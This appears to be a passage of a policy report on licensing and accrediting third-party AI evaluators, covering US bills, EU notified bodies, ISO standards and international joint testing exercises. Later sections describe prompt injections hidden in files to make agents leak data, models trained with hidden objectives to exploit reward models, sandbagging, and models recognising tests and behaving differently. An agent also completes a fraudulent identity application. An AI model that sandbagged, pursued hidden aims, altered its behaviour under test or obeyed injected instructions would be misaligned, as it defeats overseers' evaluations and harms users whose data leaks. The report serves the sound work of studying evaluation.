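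One of the study's questions, whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics" for the level of risk, matters for every other scheme. Without such metrics, a licensing agency can judge an applicant's credentials but not its accuracy. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, set aside only $25,000 for the study. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes well.

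### A federal licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the strictest of the American schemes. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would license IVOs.

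The bill would require a large developer to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would not need a licence. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge both whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and whether the developer followed them, and would report at least every six months.

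An applicant for a licence would submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on licensing decisions.

Under the bill's unusual definition, a model is adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model might offer benefits worth $20 billion but carry some chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. It would pass if that chance were 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if it were 1 in 400, an expected loss of $25 billion. No evaluator today could reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so an IVO's verdict would depend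 heavily on judgement.

The bill would nevertheless require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level. SB 813 doesn't explicitly make a wrong verdict grounds for revocation. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason to protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness in each report. Developers may then have trouble working out which recommendations matter.

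Several other provisions deal with problems that arose in older systems:

- The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get it softened after seeing the official version.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.
- If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to submit a new report.
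- GAO would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill sets no limit on how often it could change IVOs, though future regulations might. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless the injured person proved by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A careless IVO would therefore face more risk from the Under Secretary than from the courts.

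The Under Secretary would have only 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would do this work. Without enough expert staff, officials might check whether an applicant's plan was complete instead of whether it would work.

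The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including third-party audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's law among the laws the bill targets. SB 813 might survive because it places no obligation on developers.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers' models, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

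These terms resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, but evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify their own suitability and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

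The record of New York's vehicle garages and America's cannabis laboratories makes that prediction plausible. But it also applies to Illinois's law, since nobody licenses auditors there either. Illinois does at least require auditors to demonstrate competence, which gives the attorney general a requirement to enforce. A licence alone would not be enough, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

The draft also conflicts with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". Under the draft, no one would decide who was qualified. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the text didn't include "everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and argues that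 offering such a draft as a starting point signals that Anthropic would settle for it. The draft would replace state rules on third-party evaluation with only a register, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

### Accrediting testers

The schemes in Singapore and the security industry are closer to laboratory accreditation. Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme charges testers no fee, and each accreditation covers a defined scope and expires after 12 months.

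An accreditor that charges nothing loses no income when it rejects an applicant, unlike a college accreditor that depends on members' dues, but its budget depends on whoever funds it. The one-year limit is much shorter than the five years allowed for laboratories, which suits a field where a good test can become obsolete within months. However, yearly renewal creates more work for the accreditor. If it has 30 testers and can assess only ten properly each year, it will have to renew most of them on paperwork alone.

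CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity companies, introduced an accreditation for AI security testers in August 2026. Security testing is a promising place to begin, because an examiner can build a system with a known weakness and see whether the applicant finds it. CREST has long used such practical exams to certify individuals who test ordinary computer networks. Passing one would be much better evidence of an AI tester's skill than a well-written procedure. But a tester who can trick a chatbot into revealing passwords may not know how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer.

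### Certifying the company's management

*ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. A management system is the policies and routines a company uses to control its work, such as rules on who assesses a new model's risks and who can stop its release. The certifier assesses the company against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and follows ISO/IEC 42006 in doing so. An accreditor checks the certifier.

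This fits into the network that already oversees laboratories, and accreditors make the same visits and check one another in the same way. The certifier normally issues a three-year certificate and returns every year to check that the company still meets the standard.

But the certifier judges the company's routines, not its models. Suppose a developer's rules require a risk assessment before every release. The certifier can confirm that someone carried out the assessment, signed it and followed up its recommendations. It need not repeat the tests to check whether they missed a dangerous ability. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in much this way and missed the industrial silicone in PIP's breast implants. An AI company's certificate could likewise be accurate about its paperwork while providing little information about its models.

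### The EU's two systems

The EU's AI Act uses *notified bodies*, organisations that a national authority has approved to check products before sale. Notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland have checked medical devices and machinery for decades. To check AI systems, a notified body must show that it has competent staff, is independent of the developer, can protect confidential information and has suitable insurance. The national authority can suspend or withdraw its approval, and the European Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence.

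For most uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, developers assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already needed an outside check.

When a notified body does examine a system and the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. The Act also tries to prevent evaluator shopping. A developer must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused or withdrawn. A developer can still start with the body it expects to be most lenient, but it can't secretly apply to several and publish only the best result.

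General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, fall under different rules. Their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant danger and experience testing models, keeps information secure, and agrees to protect commercial secrets.

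Nobody accredits evaluators against these criteria, so the developer initially decides who meets them. The developer may also go without an outside evaluator if it searched early enough and found none who qualified, or if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The exception for a failed search is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it would be easier to trust if rejected evaluators could ask the EU's AI Office for a second opinion.

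### Standards without an accreditor

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, its access to what it must test, and its openness about how it did the work. An evaluator can cite the standard when a developer offers a bad contract. If several leading evaluators refuse to work on worse terms than the standard's, a developer can't easily use competition between them to get such terms.

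AEF-1 concerns the terms of evaluators' work more than their skill. An independent evaluator with excellent access could meet all three conditions and still run a poor test. AEF-1 was also written by people who would benefit from better access and more freedom to publish. Its conditions can still be reasonable, but an accreditation standard should also include demands that evaluators would find uncomfortable, such as publishing their error rates.

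Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a broader scheme with four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Accreditation would also be tiered, so a small firm might qualify for simpler audits while only a few organisations could take on the hardest. This would let new evaluators enter the market without pretending they could do every kind of audit.

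Brundage and colleagues model their "auditor of auditors" on a financial audit board that inspects samples of finished audits, so it can catch an auditor who signed off accounts without enough evidence. Inspectors of AI audits would need to repeat some of the tests as well as read the files.

### The schemes compared

The table compares the schemes whose legal text or published standard settles most of these points. "Developer" includes other companies that have an AI system or management system assessed.

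| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (pending) | ISO/IEC 42006 | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluator? | State agency | Nobody; the agency registers it | Nobody; the developer chooses | Commerce Department | An accreditor | A national authority |
| What do they examine? | Skills, methods, staff, independence | Information the auditor supplies | No prior check; the law demands competence and independence | A detailed plan, staff, independence | Ability to audit management systems | Competence, independence, security, insurance |
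| Who pays the evaluator? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| How long does approval last? | No term in the law | Yearly fee | No approval to expire | No term in the bill | Up to five years | No fixed term |
| What monitoring follows? | Yearly report on methods and funding | Complaints and investigations | None of the auditor itself | Reports at least every six months; extra assessments on demand | Regular visits by the accreditor | Supervision by the national authority |
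| How can it lose approval? | Suspension or termination | Removal from the register | Not applicable | Revocation, including for wrong verdicts | Suspension or withdrawal | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| What is it worth in law? | An audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence | Permission to sell covered audits | The developer meets a yearly duty | The largest developers must hire a licensed IVO | Nothing by itself | Some products can't go on sale without its certificate |

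In every scheme in the table, the company being assessed usually pays the evaluator and can usually choose it. Unlike the Gujarat reform, none of these schemes assigns the evaluator. Both state laws that deal with payment, and both federal drafts, ban payment that depends on the result, probably because such bans are easy to adopt and nobody will publicly defend paying evaluators according to their findings.

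### Which schemes would catch a bad evaluator?

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a routine check on verdicts, because it would let the Under Secretary have findings reproduced. But she would not have to use this power, and she could have the developer obtain the new assessment, in which case the developer might choose who did it. By contrast, the law requires look-behind inspections of American medical laboratories.

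Checking a random sample of assessments works less well when there are few of them. Suppose five very large developers each receive two reports a year, and two of the ten reports wrongly conclude that a developer is safe. If officials repeated two assessments at random, and a repeat always exposed the error, they would have only a 38 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Repeating five would raise that to 78 percent. In Gujarat, engineers re-measured a fifth of readings, but those came from hundreds of factories. A federal regulator with so few developers would need to repeat about half of the assessments, or repeat the riskiest ones and a few others chosen at random.

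The EU's rules for notified bodies protect best against evaluator shopping, because if one body refuses a developer, the next will know. In Illinois, a developer must publish the report it receives, but it could dismiss an auditor who seemed likely to write an unfavorable one and hire another before any report existed. California's registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which would help an investigator who already suspected a problem. AB 1405 also lets the agency adopt any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law. The agency might require auditors to record each engagement when it begins, so that cancelled audits would also be documented.

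These schemes are weakest at checking evaluators' skill. Illinois asks about experience, and SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act call for methods and qualifications. Accreditors working with ISO/IEC 42006 watch certifiers at work, but only while they audit management. None of these schemes explicitly requires evaluators to examine an AI model with a fault that the person testing them already knows about. California could add such a test without another law, because the criteria in SB 813 are only a minimum and the agency has until January 2028 to write the rest.

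## Could AI evaluators pass the tests that laboratories face?

Before California could put a test like that into its rules, someone would have to show that laboratory-style checks work on AI evaluators. An accreditor asks a water laboratory for a validated method, reference materials, a stated uncertainty, repeatable results and agreement with other laboratories. AI evaluators can already meet some of these demands. But when government safety institutes compared their results on the same model, the results differed by far more than the stated margins of error.

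### The laboratory's requirements, one by one

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and reports that the model solved 62. To validate this method, the evaluator would have to show that the tasks measure the kind of hacking that worries its client.

In July 2026 the international network of safety institutes published its first guidance on such questions. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has ten members, including the UK, the US, Singapore and Kenya. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to define the ability they want to measure and explain why their tasks measure it. If one AI model grades another's answers, the evaluator should compare a sample of those grades with human grades.

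A water laboratory can check its method against samples containing known amounts of lead, but nobody can add a known amount of general hacking ability to a model. The choice of tasks can also decide the result. In a joint exercise in 2025, one model solved about 68 percent of one set of hacking puzzles and 11 percent of another, and both figures may be accurate. An evaluator's scope of accreditation should therefore specify the kind of task and the method, since a buyer would learn very little from "hacking" alone.

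The nearest thing to a reference material is the unaltered old model that an evaluator could use to detect drift, but using it would not establish whether the evaluator's original results were right. The organiser of a comparison between evaluators would also have to check that their copies of a model were alike. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different abilities, for instance because they have compressed it.

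Repeatability is easier to achieve. In the 2025 exercise, models attempted each puzzle ten times. On the easier set, one model had both successes and failures on 49 percent of the puzzles, and another on 57 percent. An evaluator that tried each puzzle once could therefore get a noticeably different list of solved puzzles the next day. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so evaluators can get most of the available repeatability from a few extra runs.

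| Laboratory requirement | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Validated method | Evidence that the tasks measure the ability or danger in question | Partly; the network's guidance covers only some kinds of test |
| Reference material | A frozen model, or one with a planted flaw | Researchers have built examples, but evaluators have no agreed set |
| Stated uncertainty | A margin that covers chance and differences in method | Usually only the part due to chance |
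| Repeatability | The same team repeats the test on the same model | Yes, at a price |
| Agreement between laboratories | Separate teams test the same model and compare results | One small pilot published results side by side |

The guidance leaves out much of what evaluators of dangerous AI do. It covers automated tests, mainly of ability, that use existing sets of tasks. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, the interpretation of results, or AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. The network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report on a meeting in Seoul.

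### When is a gap between two evaluators just chance?

Suppose a second evaluator tests the same model on 100 hacking tasks of its own and reports a success rate of 70 percent. Each evaluator used only a sample of the tasks it could have chosen, so the results may differ because the second drew easier ones.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the error that chance produces. For the gap between two independent success rates, p₁ and p₂, each based on n tasks, it is:

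standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 100 tasks each, the standard error of the gap is √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30)/100], or about 6.7 percentage points. The 8-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors. If the evaluators' methods were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least that large in nearly a quarter of comparisons, so the gap is weak evidence that the methods differ.

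If each evaluator uses 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the same gap is about 3.8 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 comparisons. The evaluators would need about 280 tasks each for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

Good practice can make the shortage of tasks worse. An evaluator that adjusts its instructions until the model does well on some tasks can't fairly report the model's score on those tasks. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for adjustment and the rest for the reported result. An evaluator with 100 tasks might then have 25 left. A success rate of 62 percent on 25 tasks has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so readers could hardly tell whether the model is mediocre or good at hacking.

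### Using the same tasks

The evaluators could instead give the model the same 100 tasks, so that neither would draw an easier set. The comparison of their results would then depend only on the tasks that the model solved for one evaluator but not the other.

If the model solved b tasks only in the second evaluator's run and c tasks only in the first's, the gap between their scores is roughly (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors. The table shows two ways the evaluators could get scores of 62 and 70 percent.

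| | Solved for both | Only for the first evaluator | Only for the second evaluator | For neither | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results mostly match | 60 | 2 | 10 | 28 | 2.3 |
| Results often differ | 46 | 16 | 24 | 14 | 1.3 |

In the first row, 10 of the 12 differences favour the second evaluator, which would be unusual by chance. In the second row, 24 of 40 do, which would be much less unusual. Using the same tasks therefore helps most when the evaluators get the same result on most of them. The evaluators would have to share their results for each task, because this calculation can't be made from the two overall percentages.

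Neither calculation shows why the results differ. Perhaps the second evaluator gave the model ten hours per task instead of one, or a better tool for reading code. If so, testing 1,000 tasks would confirm the gap without explaining it, because more tasks reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance, not the effects of different instructions, tools and effort. A laboratory would have to include such effects in its stated uncertainty if they mattered, but an AI evaluator can report a very small margin of error that ignores them.

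### What happened when institutes compared results

The international network's first joint exercise, in autumn 2024, shows how misleading those small margins can be. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the percentage scores each institute measured on two of the sets.

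| | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, at first | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 89.9 |
| School maths problems, after joint checking | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.5 |

The maths results initially differed by as much as 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer from the model's working and how much text the model was allowed to write. A model that can solve a problem may still lose the mark if the software fails to find its answer or cuts it off before it gives one.

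In the reading test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team asked it to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. The American team got a score of 82.7, and the British team got 73.3 ± 0.4. If the margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, that 9.4-point gap is nearly 19 standard errors. Someone who saw only the British report would not have known that another competent team could get a score so much higher.

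The good agreement in maths after checking doesn't show that evaluators would pass a proficiency test, in which a laboratory reports its result before it sees anyone else's. Singapore's first answer was 89.9, and it might never have looked for the problem if it had been working alone. Maths is also easy to measure because a school maths problem has one right answer, and most evaluators of dangerous AI have no such answer to check against.

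NAAIMES now advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find broken software, but an evaluator that looks for mistakes only when it disagrees with the developer will tend to end up agreeing with it. Evaluators should also check some results that look right.

### Later exercises tested the method more than the laboratories

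The second exercise took place in February 2025. Its multilingual strand covered ten languages and involved institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the EU, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore ran all the main tests on its own platform, and the other institutes mostly helped to translate and grade, so the main results compared languages rather than laboratories.

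The same nine participants carried out the third exercise in July 2025, without the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, Singapore gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data to a stranger.

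One agent behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 percent. Each figure came from a single run. With 156 tasks, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance, as the researchers recognised.

The grading was a bigger problem. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human graders checked their judgments. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin both were stricter. Because the errors usually favour the agent, adding more tasks won't average them out.

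The human graders did not always agree with one another either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The graders were partly working out the limit while grading, whereas a laboratory that declares that water meets the legal limit applies one someone else has set.

In the second strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the hacking puzzles. They first ran the same basic test to check that their set-ups matched, then each changed different settings. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect on success. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, which is surprising after the reading test in the first exercise. This strand tried only a few variations on two models, though, which is too little evidence to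 conclude that instructions no longer matter.

This strand also revealed faults in the puzzles used to test the models. One puzzle told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the model could not download a file that a person could easily open in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. The search was crude, and a better hacker might have found a way round many of the faults. Still, such faults matter more in a test for dangerous abilities than in an ordinary exam, because they make a dangerous model look safer.

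Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. A proper comparison between laboratories could have two rounds. First, an organiser would send every evaluator the same model and ask each to measure the same ability in its usual way. The evaluators would then repeat the work with identical tasks, instructions, tools and time limits. They would submit both sets of results before seeing anyone else's. If the results varied widely in the first round but not in the second, the differences would come mainly from the evaluators' methods. If the results still varied widely in the second, some evaluators would probably be making mistakes.

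### Models with planted flaws

The organiser of a proficiency test for AI evaluators could train a model to have a particular flaw, much as the organiser of a laboratory test adds lead to water samples. The model might write secure code for everyone except customers of one bank, whose code would contain a hidden weakness. The organiser would send evaluators this model along with ordinary models and see who found the flaw.

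The test needs ordinary models as well as flawed ones, because an evaluator that calls every model dangerous will never miss a flaw. It also needs enough models that an evaluator is unlikely to pass by guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten models would get at least eight right about 5 percent of the time. With 20 models, the chance of getting at least 16 right would be under 1 percent.

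Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, developers often use a second AI system, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

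Four teams that did not know about the hidden aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed to find it. This fits the complaint that evaluators need more access than an ordinary user has, but one team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have had less suitable skills or worse luck.

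A proficiency scheme would need many such models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. The collection was designed to compare methods of investigation, but an organiser could use a similar one to compare evaluators, as long as the particular models stayed secret.

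Evaluators may also need to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In December 2025 AISI announced the results of a game that tested ten ways of detecting it. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. If an accreditor required success at this task today, there might be no evaluators that qualified. It could still use the exercise to stop evaluators from claiming they can rule out sandbagging.

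Planted flaws are imperfect test items. Researchers usually add a flaw near the end of training, and it may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Evaluators could also practise on the kinds of flaw that organisers tend to plant. And the organiser doesn't know everything else that is wrong with the model, so if an evaluator reports a genuine flaw that wasn't planted, a simple answer key would count it as a false alarm. Someone would have to investigate unexpected findings before marking them wrong.

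Finding planted flaws would be good evidence that an evaluator can search a model competently, but it would not show that the evaluator can judge how much harm a flaw would do. That harm depends on who uses the model and what protections surround it. An accreditor should include searching for flaws in the evaluator's scope of accreditation without implying that the evaluator can also judge their harm.

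### Measuring something with no known value

A water sample contains a definite amount of lead, whether or not a laboratory measures it correctly. A model may have no comparable level of danger for an evaluator to discover, since the danger could change if the developer gives the model a new tool or more criminals learn to use it. Nobody can prepare a test model with a known 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, as they could prepare water with a known amount of lead.

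Some proficiency tests score laboratories against the group's average. Doing the same with AI evaluators would mostly reward them for agreeing with one another. An organiser could instead score them on narrower questions with definite answers, such as whether a model can complete a particular break-in on a copy of a real network. Inferring a level of risk from those answers would still take judgement, and evaluators should say so in their reports.

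### When a test finds nothing

A laboratory that finds no lead can say that the water contains less than the smallest amount its method can detect, for example 1 microgram per litre. An AI evaluator that finds no dangerous ability cannot make as strong a claim.

If a model fails all 100 attempts to break into a network, its true success rate under those conditions is probably below 3 percent, because at 3 percent it would have had only about a 5 percent chance of failing every time. But the rate could easily be 0.1 percent, since it would then fail all 100 attempts about nine times out of ten. At that rate, a criminal who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

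Even this calculation assumes that the criminal is no better at using the model than the evaluator is. A criminal who writes clearer instructions or supplies a better tool may succeed on the first attempt. In the third joint exercise, doubling the amount of text one model could produce hardly improved its results on the harder puzzles. But NAAIMES cites British hacking tests in which larger budgets revealed higher success rates, so a budget that is large enough for one model may be too small for the next.

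Evaluators could report something like a laboratory's detection limit. An evaluator would write that a model failed to break into a network in 100 attempts of ten hours each, rather than that it "cannot" do so. The evaluator would also list the tools the model had and state that two specialists spent a week improving its instructions. An accreditor could test the claim by giving the evaluator a model that is known to succeed only with good instructions. If the evaluator missed that ability, readers would have reason to doubt its other negative results.

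### When the subject recognises the test

A blind test of a laboratory has to fool only the analysts, because being part of a test doesn't change a water sample. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, so a blind test of an AI evaluator may have to hide the test from the model as well.

In one task from the third joint exercise, an agent had to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number. The agent did so, describing the task as an exercise and adding that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Unrealistic tools explained many of these cases, but not all.

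A model that recognizes a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. People often worry that it will behave better, but this agent may have behaved worse because it thought nothing it did was real. An evaluator therefore can't simply correct for recognition in one direction.

Recent models appear to consider much more often that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. One new model nearly always considered that it might be in a test. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but an evaluator can no longer assume that it takes a test scenario at face value.

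NAAIMES notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. For now, evaluators can make their tests more realistic, report how often the model mentions being tested, and check whether it behaves differently when it does. An accreditor could require these steps, but it could not honestly certify that they had solved the problem.

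### How far audits fall short

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares AI audits with those in older industries. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how an AI system works with its parts, its users or other systems. They then looked for features that are routine in aviation, including independent auditors and an agreed standard.

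About two-thirds of the documents only proposed or described an audit method. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of the audits involved no independent outsider. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together the documents covered 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust, so two audits of the same system might assess few of the same ones.

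These figures probably make current practice look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, so they would have missed confidential commercial audits and everything since. They also studied only one kind of audit. But the lack of agreed training and standards is not limited to that kind. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also describes standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as being at an early stage. Kim and colleagues designed interview questions and a scoring guide, and tried them on a company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing. The materials helped to find problems, but the researchers applied them themselves, so the trial did not show whether other people would reach the same scores.

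Canada's national accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada, had a chance to study that question in a trial with one bank, ATB Financial. The accounting firm EY assessed the bank's management of AI against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The Responsible AI Institute assessed one of the bank's systems, which makes recommendations to customers, against its own scheme of about 100 questions. The council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) says one aim was to learn whether the draft standard was clear enough for assessors to apply it repeatably.

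It caused a good deal of confusion, and participants had to discuss what "organization" and "bias" covered. EY and the bank had most trouble establishing whether the bank's list of AI models was complete, since staff may use AI built into ordinary office software. If the list is incomplete, an assessor can examine every model on it perfectly and still miss the one that causes harm.

After the assessment, the bank scored better on a government questionnaire about how it reduces AI risks. That is mildly encouraging, but there was no second bank for comparison, and EY had also helped the bank improve, which a certifier normally may not do. The Responsible AI Institute was applying a scheme it had written itself, with a partner to carry out technical tests but no formal auditor.

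The trial could reveal unclear wording, but it couldn't measure repeatability, because only one organisation carried out each assessment. A second certifier could have assessed the same bank without seeing EY's findings. That would have cost more, but the bank had already gathered the evidence, and the accreditor would have learned whether the decision to certify depended on who assessed the bank.

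## Should government safety institutes be accredited, and by whom?

Like private AI evaluators, government safety institutes test advanced models without anyone routinely checking their tests, and most institutes see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. These limits weaken the case for having the institutes judge private evaluators, though their testing experience seems to suit them to the role.

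### What the institutes do, and on what authority

The UK set up AISI in November 2023. It tests models before release, studies how to test them better and publishes Inspect, software that other institutes and independent evaluators use to run tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but it has no legal power to make a developer share a model. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Such a law could make AISI more permanent without giving it any right of access.

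In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House soon reversed its request, and AISI regained access after 17 days, but a foreign government's request had been enough to interrupt AISI's main work.

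The American institute, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and no statute establishes it. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had given the centre at most $10 million for 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but later withdrew the amendment.

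American developers do not have to cooperate with CAISI. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, an executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, created a voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities and disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance. The EU's AI Office is unusual in having a legal right of access.

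British campaigners disagree about whether AISI should gain such powers. ControlAI wants to turn it into an independent regulator that enforces safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent of government but argues that regulatory powers would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. Parliament could give AISI the right to examine models and give another body the power to stop a release, so that AISI's testers would have to defend only their measurements.

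### Why one body should not do every job

Suppose a government safety institute tests models, writes standards for testing them and accredits private evaluators. Its standard allows a model two hours for each hacking task, and on that basis it has reported that a certain model cannot break into a company's network. A private firm gives the same model ten hours, watches it break in and applies for accreditation. If the institute approves the firm's method, it concedes that its own report was misleading and its standard too weak. Its staff might reject the application in good faith, because they chose the two-hour limit and still believe in it.

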